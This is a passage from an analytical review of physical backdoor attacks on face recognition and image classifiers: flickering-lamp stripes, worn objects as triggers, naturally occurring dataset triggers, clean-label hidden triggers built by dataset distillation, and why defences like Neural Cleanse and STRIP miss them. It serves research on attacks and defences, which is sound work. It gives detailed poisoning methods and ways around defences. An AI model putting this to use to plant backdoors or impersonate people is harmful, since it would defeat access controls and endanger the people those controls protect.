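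The simulation also gave the network ordinary photographs of the victim, which a real victim might not supply. If the victim registers only under the lamp, all their images will be striped, and the network might rely entirely on the stripes, as a network did on the trigger when Turner and colleagues poisoned an entire class. The victim might then be refused entry and asked to register again under different lighting.

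Li and colleagues estimate that the camera could collect 20 striped images in about a second of video. But frames from one second of video are nearly identical, while the PubFig images are separate photographs of the person, so the network would probably learn less from the video frames.

The simulations also included only one victim at a time. If several employees registered under the same lamp, the same stripes would appear under several names, and the attacker could probably not choose which of those names a retrained network would give. The attacker wouldn't have this problem with a verification system, which compares the face only with the record of the person the attacker claims to be.

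In verification, attacks using the plain stripes were unreliable. At Baidu they succeeded 16.8% of the time, and victims who had registered under the stripes were verified as themselves only 74.6% of the time. The coloured stripes did better on both measures. The Clarify test is less realistic than the Baidu test because Clarify returned representations, which Li and colleagues compared using a threshold they set themselves.

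### Ten pairs of people under a real lamp

Li and colleagues tested the attack physically with five participants, who formed ten pairs, and photographed them with two phones in an office setting. The lamp was about half a metre from the phone. Without flicker, the systems accepted every participant as themselves and nobody as someone else. With flicker, between 10% and 40% of the attacks succeeded within three attempts, depending on the conditions. Victims who had registered under the lamp were still accepted as themselves every time.

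The peak of 40% is four of the ten pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%, and these pairs share the same five people. The 40% is also the best result from several conditions, and selecting the best tends to overstate the true rate. By the same calculation as before, 40% corresponds to a chance of about 16% per attempt.

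The attack's success depended heavily on the lamp's distance from the camera. In a test with one phone and SphereFace, 20% of attacks succeeded at one metre and none at one and a half metres.

Li and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between simulation and reality. Their participants' faces and lighting differed from the LFW photographs, the sensors added noise, and automatic exposure could change the stripes between registration and attack. The attacker also can't control the stripes' position, which depends on when the camera starts. The network's outputs for two striped faces are less similar when the stripes don't line up, so the attacker needs more than one attempt.

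A more basic limit is that the physical test covered only verification, which Li and colleagues chose because most commercial systems they knew of supported only that. They therefore never retrained a network on photographs taken under the real lamp. In 2017, Chen and colleagues had trained networks on real photographs of people in glasses, labeled with false names. The glasses experiment is therefore more direct evidence than the lamp test that camera photographs can plant a backdoor in a network's weights.

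Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) obtained much higher success rates with a similar lamp in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation*. They also put both the registered user and the attacker under flickering light. With three volunteers and one phone, they fooled three public face networks (Dlib, FaceNet and ArcFace) in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the network and the flicker. They do not cite Li and colleagues, and an earlier version of their paper dates from 2020, so the work is independent.

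These figures support the basic effect, but they don't establish the success rate an attacker could expect. Fang and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure, whereas Li and colleagues left the phones on automatic exposure. The volunteers' faces were less than 30 centimetres from the camera, and three volunteers make only three pairs. Fang and colleagues write that the attack still worked with other lamps on and daylight coming through windows, but they give no success rates for those conditions.

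They also used the lamp to keep face detectors from finding a face. With wider stripes, the detectors missed the face in more than nine out of ten pictures. An impersonator would fail this way, since the system has to find a face before it can compare it.

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, list Li and colleagues' attack among backdoors that use light, but did not test it.

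### A fixed network and a striped record

The verification attack is arguably not a backdoor in the network, because it leaves SphereFace unchanged. The attacker also lacks the control over training data that Vassilev and colleagues expect of a backdoor attack. Fang and colleagues call their own attack adversarial, although they use essentially the same acceptance condition as Li and colleagues. On that view, the lamp exploits a weakness that the network already has, as an adversarial sticker does.

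There is also a case for calling this a backdoor, because the attacker prepares the system in advance, it works normally for its users, and a trigger later opens it to someone else. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) used the word for an attack on stored records in *Biometric Backdoors*, where they studied systems that update a user's record from new samples. Their attacker submits a series of samples that gradually lead from the attacker's own record to the victim's, until the system accepts both people.

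The closest parallel is an attack on voice recognition by a different team. In *Enrollment-stage Backdoor Attacks on Speaker Recognition Systems via Adversarial Ultrasound*, Li, Ze and colleagues (2023) distinguish three stages: the provider trains the network, the user enrols by speaking, and the system later compares voices. Their attacker plays a sound that people cannot hear while the victim enrols. The stored voiceprint then matches both victim and attacker, although the network has not changed. They call this a backdoor in the enrolment stage, which is more exact than a backdoor in the network.

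*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) describes a backdoor that the attacker plants by interfering with the training of the network that compares faces. This backdoor would remain even if the owner replaced the whole database of registered faces, because that doesn't require retraining the network. Li and colleagues' verification scenario instead depends on the striped photograph. If the victim deletes it and registers again in daylight, the attacker has to start over, although the network is just as vulnerable to the same attack with another flickering lamp.

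The recognition scenario meets the usual definition of a backdoor because the owner's retraining stores the link between the stripes and the name in the model's weights. The verification scenario is better described as a backdoor in the system's records.

### Attempts to remove the stripes or the backdoor

The difference also determines which defences can apply. Li and colleagues tried two methods of repairing a network, but only on the retrained PubFig network, because both require information about the network's classes. Neural Cleanse reconstructed patterns that looked nothing like the real trigger, as in Yao and colleagues' test. The other method removes neurons that react unusually strongly. At the setting Li and colleagues considered a reasonable compromise, the attack still worked about 75% of the time with plain stripes and 80% with coloured ones. Stricter settings lowered accuracy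 for everyone else.

They also tried software that removes stripes from images, which can be used with either kind of system.

| Defence | Type of system | Success with plain stripes, before and after (%) | Success with coloured stripes, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Recognition | 76.6 / 53.0 | 88.6 / 79.0 |
| Stripe removal | Recognition | 76.6 / 25.5 | 88.6 / 79.8 |
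| Stripe removal | Verification | 34.1 / 18.1 | 81.7 / 52.8 |

The coloured stripes withstood every defence better than the plain ones. Removing the stripes also removed some of the face's texture. In verification with plain stripes, the share of victims who could pass as themselves dropped from 92.2% to 83.6%.

Fang and colleagues tried a similar defence, a filter that blocks regular patterns. It too was only partly effective, stopping between 13% and 52% of their impersonations.

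A system could refuse any striped photograph, but Li and colleagues object that ordinary fluorescent lamps can also leave stripes, so it would refuse honest users too. This objection is fair for a door that people use every day but weaker for registration, which happens once and where a clerk can ask for a second photograph in another room. They didn't test changes to the camera either. A sensor that exposes all its pixels at once would record the flicker as a brighter or darker picture, without stripes.

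### What the attacker needs to know and control

The "No" under "Knowledge of DNN" is better supported because Li and colleagues attacked other systems as well as SphereFace, the network on which they designed the light pattern. They used different photographs for designing the pattern and for attacking SphereFace, and relied only on the network's decisions, so the SphereFace attack is still black-box by their own definition. But it doesn't show whether the pattern works on an unfamiliar network.

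The coloured stripes succeeded between 85.2% and 88.6% of the time on VGGFace, Baidu and Clarify, slightly more often than on SphereFace itself. The attacker therefore needs a surrogate model but no knowledge of the victim's network. With plain stripes, the results varied too much between systems for an attacker to predict them.

The design of the LED light relied on predictions from SphereFace, even when the target was another system. *LASERGUIDER* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on laser light as a trigger, states that the design relies on the target network's predictions, which is true only of the test on SphereFace.

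The attacker does need to know something about the camera, a requirement the 2020 comparison has no heading for. The width and contrast of the stripes depend on how fast the sensor moves from line to line and how long it exposes each one. Li and colleagues based their simulation on values common in phones. Their example for the line timing was the Galaxy S10, one of the two phones in their physical test. They have not shown how well the pattern would work on a camera with very different timing.

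The "No" under "Label poisoning" is right for both scenarios because the registered face really is the victim's. Verification also involves no training, so there are no training labels to poison. The "Yes" under "Physically generated" is right for the threat model and the test with five people. But the rates for recognition come entirely from stripes added to photographs by computer, so they are evidence about a digital trigger that imitates a physical one.

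The attacker needs to control the lighting on two occasions, but doesn't need access to the network or its database. The first lamp must be close to the victim's face before the victim registers. The second must produce much the same flicker near the camera when the attacker arrives. An employee who can change a bulb in the registration office might manage the first, but would still have to set up the second at a guarded door. A victim who registers at home with a phone is harder to reach, although a thief who has the phone could set up the second lamp anywhere.

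Xu and colleagues stress that the attack depends on the registration stage, that the lamp has to be very close, and that the attacker must install it beforehand and cannot operate from a distance. The results at one and a half metres support the point about distance. They concede, however, that having to prepare a trigger in advance and be physically close matters little to an attacker who wants to pass as someone else, since the attacker has to stand in front of the camera anyway.

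Li and colleagues suggest that similar light could mislead a self-driving car at night. Unlike a face recognition system, a car's camera has no registration stage that would let an attacker add striped photographs. The attacker would have to get striped images into the training data some other way, or exploit the network's existing weaknesses without a backdoor.

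## Everyday objects worn on the face

An attacker who wears the trigger doesn't need a lamp or control over the lighting. In their 2021 study of worn objects, Wenger and colleagues assume an attacker who can add photographs with false labels to the training set. The attacker knows nothing about the network's layers or weights and cannot control how its owner trains it. Chen and colleagues made much the same assumptions in 2017, but they physically tested only two pairs of glasses on five people, with uneven results.

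This attack is physically generated, requires no knowledge of the DNN and involves label poisoning. None of the seven attacks in the 2020 comparison, which uses these three criteria, has this combination.

Two further assumptions favour the attacker: that they can photograph people from the training set wearing the object, and that they can do so for every person the network has to recognise.

### Ten volunteers and seven objects

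Wenger and colleagues chose seven objects that anyone can buy: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, an outlined temporary tattoo, a filled-in one, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore one of the objects in 2,670 photographs and none in the other 535.

For each test, the researchers picked one volunteer as the target. They randomly selected photographs of people wearing the object, labelled them all with the target's name regardless of who was pictured, and mixed them with 80% of the clean photographs. They used the remaining photographs for testing. They repeated this with each of the ten volunteers as the target and averaged the results.

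There were too few photographs to train a face network from scratch, so Wenger and colleagues started with three networks already trained on a large public collection of faces. They gave each network a new last layer and retrained only the last two layers. They also added flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the photographs to the training data.

The table shows the results when a quarter of the training photographs were poisoned. Each cell lists the attack success rate, then the clean accuracy, both in per cent.

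| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no backdoor) | 10 / 100 | 10 / 100 | 10 / 99 |
| Dot stickers | 100 / 98 | 96 / 90 | 98 / 90 |
| Sunglasses | 100 / 100 | 94 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 / 99 | 95 / 92 | 99 / 90 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 / 99 | 95 / 93 | 99 / 90 |
| White tape | 98 / 98 | 81 / 94 | 95 / 97 |
| Bandana | 98 / 100 | 98 / 94 | 99 / 100 |
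| Earrings | 69 / 92 | 85 / 63 | 58 / 89 |

Wenger and colleagues write that every object except the earrings succeeded more than 90% of the time, with a negligible effect on clean accuracy. However, white tape on DenseNet did not exceed 90%. The effect on clean accuracy was negligible for VGG16, but on the other two networks the dots lowered it by nine or ten points, which an owner who tested the network would notice.

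The success rates appear to include photographs of the target. A network without a backdoor scored 10% (first row), the rate expected if one test photograph in ten showed the target. Including them inflates the high rates only slightly. The 69% for earrings on VGG16 would drop to about 66% without them.

According to Wenger and colleagues, the attacker has to poison 15 to 25% of the training data. Their clean training set has only 428 photographs, so this means roughly 75 to 143 poisoned ones. That is not many more than the 57 that were enough for Chen and colleagues' edited sunglasses, which made up only 0.01% of a training set of about 600,000 images.

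The poison would be easier to spot in such a small set. The target has about 43 clean training photographs. At a poisoning rate of 25%, the attacker adds more than three times that number under the target's name. About nine in ten of the added photographs show somebody else, so anyone who opened the target's folder would see mostly other people.

The test was also easier than the 2017 glasses experiment, in which the person in front of the camera had no photographs in the training data. Wenger and colleagues chose the poisoned photographs at random, so the training set almost certainly included photographs of every volunteer wearing the object, labeled as the target. The network could have learned to identify these ten particular people as the target when they wore a bandana, so the results are little evidence that the attack would work for a stranger in the same bandana.

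The sunglasses and the bandana kept working as triggers when Wenger and colleagues blurred the test photographs, compressed them or added noise, even where clean accuracy visibly dropped. With some of the smaller objects, the attack's success rate fell along with clean accuracy. A backdoored network also recognised the bandana in 95% of faces taken from new videos of the volunteers in a different setting.

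A smaller test suggests that the attack isn't limited to faces. The researchers stuck a yellow smiley on everyday objects such as backpacks, mugs and running shoes. Once a tenth of the training data was poisoned, the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy on clean images both levelled off at around 90%.

### Why earrings fail

With earrings as the trigger, poisoning more data worsened the attacker's results. At a poisoning rate of 40%, the attack's success rate on VGG16 reached only 80%, and clean accuracy fell to 75%.

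Wenger and colleagues edited the photographs to test the effect of position. When they moved the earring to the middle of the face and trained again, the success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck, the rates fell to 81% and 72%. Size doesn't explain the earrings' lower success rate, because the tattoos are about as small and worked well.

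A map of the image regions that most influenced the network's decision showed that it still relied on facial features, even with an earring in the picture. Its earlier layers had learned to recognise faces from a huge collection, and retraining changed only the last two layers. If the owner retrained more of the network, it might respond to earrings too, but the study doesn't test this.

Clean accuracy falls because the network can barely use the earring and instead links the false label to the wearers' facial features. It then labels clean photographs of those people as the target. Wenger and colleagues found this pattern in the network's mistakes.

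It also explains a result on DenseNet, where the attack with sunglasses at the neck still succeeded 100% of the time but clean accuracy was only 82%. A network that predicts the target label too often will also have a high attack success rate. The object's position therefore affects clean accuracy more than attack success.

### An attacker who reaches ten classes out of 75

Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker who supplies only part of the training data, as a hired worker might. They combined their ten volunteers with 65 public figures from the PubFig collection and chose the target from the public figures. The attacker poisoned a quarter of the photographs they supplied, so the poisoned share of the whole training set was smaller.

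| Object | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 |
| Bandana | 98 |
| Tattoo, outline | 97 |
| Dot stickers | 85 |
| White tape | 68 |

The attacker no longer needs to control every class, which removes one of the two generous assumptions. In another test with up to 500 people in the network, attacks using the sunglasses and the bandana still succeeded more than 95% of the time. But the same ten volunteers wore the objects in these tests, so the results apply to an insider who is already registered and wants to pass as someone else.

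### Other objects that set off the backdoor

Many people own bandanas, so a bandana is a less distinctive trigger than a digital pattern can be. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 other accessories, including scarves, masks, hats and jewellery. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. An owner who tested the network on people wearing such accessories might soon become suspicious.

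The sunglasses backdoor seemed more precise. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it at all. This was because three of the volunteers wore ordinary eyeglasses in their clean photographs, so the network had learned that glasses alone do not indicate the target. When the researchers removed these three people and trained new networks, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

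An attacker can reduce such false alarms by adding correctly labelled photographs of people wearing similar objects. Wenger and colleagues did this with five other bandanas, which made false alarms much rarer but did not eliminate them. The attacker also has to take more photographs and get them into the training set.

### Edited images in place of photographs

The attacker's hardest task is persuading people to pose wearing the object. Wenger and colleagues tested whether an attacker could instead paste a picture of the sunglasses or the bandana onto clean photographs. Although the network trained only on these edited images, people wearing the real objects activated the backdoor about as often as new edited images did.

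With such stand-ins, the attacker needs only ordinary photographs of the people and one picture of the object. The attack would then get a "No" under "Physically generated" in the 2020 comparison, as Chen and colleagues' glasses do, even though the attacker wears a real bandana in front of the camera.

*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* seems to contradict this finding. It describes a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 that used a black and grey square of three by three pixels as the trigger. The attack succeeded every time when the square was in its usual corner, but moving the square two or three pixels in the test images dropped the success rate below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, and flipping the whole image from left to right cut the success rate to about 1%.

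The trigger in that experiment was fixed as well as digital, and its fixed position and appearance account for the failure. Each poisoned training image had the same pixels in the same place, so the network had no reason to learn anything more general. The researchers then flipped and shrank the poisoned images at random during training. If $T$ stands for one such random change and $\mathbb{E}_T$ for the average over all of them, the objective becomes

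$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N_c} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{N_p} L\big(f_\theta(T(\tilde{x}_j)),\, \tilde{y}_j\big)\right]$$

The network now has to give the attacker's label wherever the square ends up. After this training, the attack's success rate was 100% even when the test images were flipped or shrunk. The researchers also printed a few images and photographed them from near and far. The varied trigger worked in all of these photographs and the fixed one failed, but the sample is too small to estimate a success rate.

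Wenger and colleagues' training data had this variety from the start because their volunteers stood at different angles and in different light. The flipped, rotated and shifted copies added more. An owner who makes such copies to improve accuracy unknowingly helps the attacker, as Turner and colleagues also found.

A larger trigger is also less affected by small shifts in position. If a pair of sunglasses 100 pixels wide moves three pixels to the side, it still covers 97% of its old width, whereas a square three pixels wide would no longer cover any of its old position. Sunglasses also sit over the eyes, so their position relative to the face hardly changes.

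Both findings can therefore be true. Edited images can replace photographs if the object in them varies roughly as it will in front of the camera. But Wenger and colleagues tested only two large objects on faces, and the result may not carry over to other tasks. *BadDet+* (2026), a paper about networks that locate objects in a scene, cites work by Doan and colleagues in which digitally added triggers generalised poorly to real traffic signs. Doan and colleagues addressed this by including photographs of real triggers.

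More recent attacks deliberately vary how the trigger appears in the training images. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug, pictured from several angles and added in many positions and sizes so that the backdoor works at different distances. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses an image generator to draw a new version of the object into each picture. In its example, the trigger is a red flower added digitally to photographs of dogs, and a real red flower is the physical counterpart. A language model suggests objects that suit the scenes, and another model checks that the result looks natural. The attacker doesn't need to photograph anyone, but the altered images still need false labels.

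### Trigger objects already in public datasets

Some photographs an attacker could use already exist. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger and colleagues searched ImageNet and Open Images, two large public collections, for objects that often appear with other objects. If many pictures show a pencil on a desk, an attacker can make the pencil a trigger by relabeling them as "chair", without altering the pictures themselves.

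The search treats each kind of object as a point and links two points if the objects appear in the same picture, weighting the link by how often they do. A good trigger has strong links to many other objects. The researchers then select classes that often appear with the trigger but rarely with one another, because overlaps among them would confuse the network. One trigger they found was jeans, which appear in pictures labelled "guitar", "motorcycle", "umbrella" and "skateboard", among others.

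On Open Images, with a fifth of the training data poisoned, the average success rate was 68%, and clean accuracy fell from 79% to 72%. Without the step that avoids overlaps, the success rate was 63% and clean accuracy was 58%.

These figures are much lower than those for objects worn on the face, perhaps because jeans come in many colours and cuts and may be half hidden in a picture. The attacker also can't easily control a trigger that millions of people wear. With this approach, the attacker doesn't need to make images but has to change labels in an existing collection, which may be harder than contributing new photographs. Wenger and colleagues intended the method mainly to give researchers material for testing defences.

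### Four defences and the assumptions behind them

Wenger and colleagues (2021) tested four defences on backdoored models trained with 25% poisoned data, including VGG16-type face networks. Neural Cleanse examines the finished network, so its column gives the share of backdoored networks it flagged. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned training images, while STRIP looks for triggers in images the network receives in use. The columns for these three defences give the average share of poisoned images they found.

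| Object | Neural Cleanse (%) | Activation Clustering (%) | Spectral Signatures (%) | STRIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60 | 43 | 44 | 34 |
| Sunglasses | 10 | 47 | 41 | 41 |
| Tattoo, outline | 0 | 54 | 43 | 11 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0 | 48 | 44 | 21 |
| White tape | 30 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Bandana | 0 | 42 | 45 | 39 |

Trigger size can't fully explain why Neural Cleanse missed physical triggers. The method assumes that the trigger is a small change, and a bandana covers much of the face, but the tattoos are small and escaped detection completely.

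Activation Clustering relies on images with the trigger activating different neurons from clean ones. For the worn objects, the two sets of neurons overlapped heavily, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. Wenger and colleagues suggest this is because the network has already learned to recognize such objects from clean images, unlike artificial patterns. The method's false positive rate was 58 to 74%, so it was no better than guessing.

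Spectral Signatures relies on the same idea but searches for statistical outliers. It found about 40% of the poisoned photographs, so about 86 of 143 would remain. These would still make up about 17% of the training set if the method removed no clean photographs. When the researchers deleted the flagged photographs and retrained the network, the attack's success rate fell by less than two percentage points.

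The STRIP defense blends each incoming image with random clean images. It relies on the trigger staying visible in the blend and forcing the same prediction each time, as a bright digital pattern does. A real object fades into the blend, so the network's predictions vary just as they do for a clean image.

The triggers from public datasets gave similar results. Neural Cleanse flagged the right class in 16% of networks. Activation Clustering found about 10% of the poisoned images, and STRIP found 4%. Spectral Signatures found 65%, but removing the flagged images and retraining lowered the attack's success rate by only four percentage points on average.

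### Can a defender tell a trigger from an ordinary feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that these failures have a more basic cause than inadequate detectors. They define a feature as any function that maps an image to yes or no, such as "contains cat ears". By this definition, "contains the trigger" is also a feature, and it predicts a label just as cat ears do.

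They support the argument with two examples from ImageNet. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels correct. Networks trained on these pictures tended to classify pictures of other things as "cat" when a hat appeared in them. But a dataset with many cats in hats could also arise without an attacker. In the other, they left the training data unchanged. A network trained on ImageNet's own pictures of tennis balls already learns to classify other pictures as "tennis ball" when someone adds a ball to them.

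A defender cannot tell from the data alone that the hats are an attack and the tennis balls are an accident, so they must assume something about natural images or about the attack. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Wenger and colleagues' results fit this account, because the worn objects violated the assumptions of all four defences without any special design.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, give further evidence that the distinction is unclear. They examined 56 models that nobody had deliberately poisoned and found 315 natural backdoors, meaning fixed changes that make a model misclassify many inputs. One patch covering 0.9% of the image led a network to give the same wrong answer for 93.8% of ImageNet's validation images. Existing scanners could find at most 65 of the 315. But an attacker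 has to compute many of these changes from the model, so they are more like adversarial examples than everyday objects such as hats.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the training set. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average output for images with feature $\phi$ after training on exactly $k$ other images that have it. The output here is the margin by which the score of an image's given label exceeds the others. The strength of the feature is

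$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

If the average margin is 1.0 after training on ten images with a red square and 1.2 after training on eleven, the strength at ten is 0.2. A successful trigger has no effect when no training images contain it and a large effect when enough do, so its strength must be high somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to prefer the weaker one.

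The last step is open to objection because an owner who wants to keep strangers out needs to find the sunglasses, even if some harmless feature is stronger. A defence that deletes images with the harmless feature would lower accuracy without stopping the attack.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on eight versions of two attacks on CIFAR-10. For each version, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of the training images to estimate each image's influence, then removed the most suspicious 10% of images, or 20% in one case. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. In one version, the trigger's measured strength was almost zero until they used smaller subsets, because the original ones held so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. All the triggers were digital, so the experiments don't show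 whether a worn bandana would also be the strongest feature.

### Defences aimed at objects on the face

Raj and colleagues assume, more specifically, that the trigger resembles an item in a collection of common accessories. (Their paper dates from 2021, though they posted it publicly in 2025.) Their method guesses which object is the trigger and can also judge whether a network has a backdoor. In a test with ten clean and ten backdoored networks, it detected 94% of the backdoored ones at the chosen setting but also flagged half of the clean ones.

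Raj and colleagues see these false alarms as a sign of unintended backdoors, which agrees with Tao and colleagues' findings. But a method that gives false alarms on half of clean networks is still of limited use to an owner deciding whether to use a network. Raj and colleagues also pasted the objects into the images digitally. Their method can, however, activate a backdoor without identifying the exact object. For triggers that combine two accessories, the right pair was among its first five guesses only 20% of the time, but the objects it proposed still activated the backdoor in 89% of images on average.

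A newer proposal, *From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), uses five models that can describe pictures in words, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to check each image for anything suspicious. If at least three flag an image, the method treats it as poisoned and adds computed noise to cancel the trigger. Wahida and colleagues report that the method detects and corrects poisoned images with 100% accuracy.

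We can infer little about real objects from that result. The triggers were digital patches and make-up, tested on 100 images from each of three collections, one of which is not specifically of faces. The models' instructions cover glasses and hats only if they look digitally inserted or inconsistent, and a photograph of someone in real sunglasses shows neither sign. If the models flagged it anyway, they would presumably also flag every honest user in sunglasses.

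Wahida and colleagues assume that the owner has no verified clean data, but their correction step uses a network trained only on clean data. It also uses the true name of the person in the image, which is what a face recognition system at a door is meant to determine.

An owner could also detect the poison by its false labels, without finding the trigger. In Wenger and colleagues' main test, most photographs under the target's name showed other people. An owner with a face-matching network from a trusted source could compare all the photographs filed under each name and remove those that don't match. This assumes that the matching network has no backdoor of its own and can recognise a face partly covered by a bandana. Wenger and colleagues did not test such a check, and it would find nothing if the attacker had photographed only the target and labelled the photographs correctly.

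## Physical triggers with correct labels

An attacker who can't falsify labels could photograph the target wearing a pair of sunglasses and submit the pictures under the target's real name. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) tested this with about 30 images. When another person wore the same sunglasses, the network never classified that person as the target. As in Turner and colleagues' tests, adding a trigger to correctly labelled images was not enough for the attack to work.

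Poisoning far more images can overcome this, but it makes the attack easier to detect. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) ran three older digital attacks with correct labels on CIFAR-10. All three exceeded a 90% success rate when 70% of the target class was poisoned. At that level of poisoning, accuracy on clean images of the target class had dropped from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%, so an owner who compared the classes would notice.

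Dao and colleagues' own attack needs few images and keeps the object out of the training data altogether.

### A trigger that never appears in the training images

In one example, an employee wants the company's face recognition system to identify him as the chief executive whenever he wears a certain pair of sunglasses. He slightly changes the pixels in existing photographs of the executive so that training on them affects the network in much the same way as training on photographs of himself in the sunglasses, falsely labelled with the executive's name. The altered photographs still show the executive, without the sunglasses, so their labels are correct.

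This is called a hidden trigger. Saha and colleagues used the idea with digital patterns in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2020). The employee is the source class, the class whose images the attacker wants the network to mislabel.

Let $P(\delta)$ be the executive's photographs after pixel changes $\delta$, with their true labels, and let $\tilde{D}$ be photographs of the employee in sunglasses, labelled with the executive's name. If $L_S(\theta)$ is the average loss on a set of images $S$, the attacker looks for changes $\delta$ such that

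$$\arg\min_{\theta} L_{P(\delta)}(\theta) \;\approx\; \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\tilde{D}}(\theta)$$

Dao and colleagues use dataset distillation, an existing technique for compressing a large training set into a small one that teaches a network almost the same things. They compress the falsely labelled photographs into faint changes to a few correctly labelled ones. Training on either set of photographs should lead to nearly the same weights.

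An exact solution would require fully training a network to find out what each change to the pixels does, so Dao and colleagues tried three approximations.

### Matching features, gradients and weights

Feature matching compares the representations that the two sets of photographs produce in a network's later layers. If $f(x)$ is the representation of image $x$, the attacker adjusts the pixels to reduce

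$$A_{\text{FM}} = \left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\tilde{x}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x_j + \delta_j) \right\|^2$$

where the $\tilde{x}_i$ are $n$ photographs of the employee in sunglasses and the $x_j$ are $m$ photographs of the executive. Suppose a representation had only two numbers. The employee's photographs average (6, 2) and the executive's average (1, 5), so the squared distance is 25 + 9 = 34. If the changes move the executive's average to (5, 3), the distance drops to 2. The owner then trains the last layer to give the executive's name to lists near (5, 3), and the employee in sunglasses produces lists close to those.

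Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor also brought two people's representations together, but by altering the network's weights. Here the attacker changes the pixels and keeps the weights of their own copy fixed. The method works best if the owner's network produces the same representations as the attacker's copy. This happens when both start from the same public network and the owner freezes its earlier layers.

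Gradient matching doesn't require the two sets of images to have similar representations. It compares the changes that they would make to the weights. Let $g_d$ be the gradient of the loss on the falsely labelled photographs, a list with one number for each weight that determines how a training step changes it. Let $g_p(\delta)$ be the gradient on the altered photographs of the executive. The attacker reduces

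$$A_{\text{GM}} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_p(\delta),\, g_d \rangle}{\|g_p(\delta)\|\,\|g_d\|}$$

The cosine distance between the two gradients is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. For a network with two weights and gradients (4, 3) and (3, 4), it is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. A training step on the correctly labelled images would then move the weights in almost the same way as a step with false labels.

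Parameter matching looks further ahead. The attacker trains one copy of the network for $m$ steps on the falsely labelled photographs, which takes its weights from $\theta^*_t$ to $\theta^*_{t+m}$. Another copy starts from the same weights and takes a single step on the altered images, reaching $\theta_{t+1}(\delta)$. The attacker adjusts the pixels to reduce

$$A_{\text{PM}} = \frac{\|\theta^*_{t+m} - \theta_{t+1}(\delta)\|^2}{\|\theta^*_{t+m} - \theta^*_t\|^2}$$

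The ratio is 1 if the single step covers none of the distance that the other copy travelled in $m$ steps, and 0 if it covers all of it.

The main practical difficulty is that the owner's network will never develop exactly like the attacker's copy, because training is partly random and the owner chooses the settings. Dao and colleagues reduce this mismatch by preparing the images on several networks at different stages of training and retraining those networks as the images change.

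The paper's title suggests that distillation's contribution is clearer than it is. Gradient matching minimises the same quantity as Sleeper Agent, a hidden-trigger attack from 2022, and Dao and colleagues describe it as an enhanced variant of that attack. In their comparison on animal pictures, the success rate rose from 62.9% to 74.2% with one object and from 51.1% to 65.5% with another. But Sleeper Agent had a strict limit on how far each pixel could change, whereas the new version was only penalised for exceeding it, so larger changes may explain part of the gain.

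Feature matching improved much more. It reached success rates of 57.5% and 30.1%, compared with about 1% or less for the 2020 attack, which pairs each poisoned image with one photograph of the trigger instead of comparing averages.

### Results for faces and animals

For the face tests, Dao and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects, then added 90 public figures from the PubFig collection. For the animal tests, they combined a public collection of 45 kinds of mammal with their own photographs of cats, some with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. They wanted the network to label a cat with a tennis ball "koala" and a cat with a phone "red panda".

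They poisoned 10% of the target class each time, which was 26 to 30 images, or roughly 0.25% of the whole training set. The owner started from a pretrained network and retrained either its last layer or all of it. For comparison, they ran two attacks with false labels, one using real photographs of the object and one using images with the object pasted in. All figures are attack success rates in per cent.

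| Object and layers retrained | False labels, real photographs | False labels, pasted object | Parameter matching | Gradient matching | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, last layer | 99.3 | 72.7 | 88.6 | 95.2 | 98.2 |
| Sunglasses, all layers | 99.5 | 17.3 | 65.8 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| Fake beard, last layer | 99.7 | 85.7 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 |
| Fake beard, all layers | 100 | 59.5 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
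| Tennis ball, last layer | 89.9 | 72.6 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 93.7 |
| Tennis ball, all layers | 73.0 | 26.6 | 26.9 | 75.3 | 59.2 |
| Phone, last layer | 77.9 | 35.0 | 84.7 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
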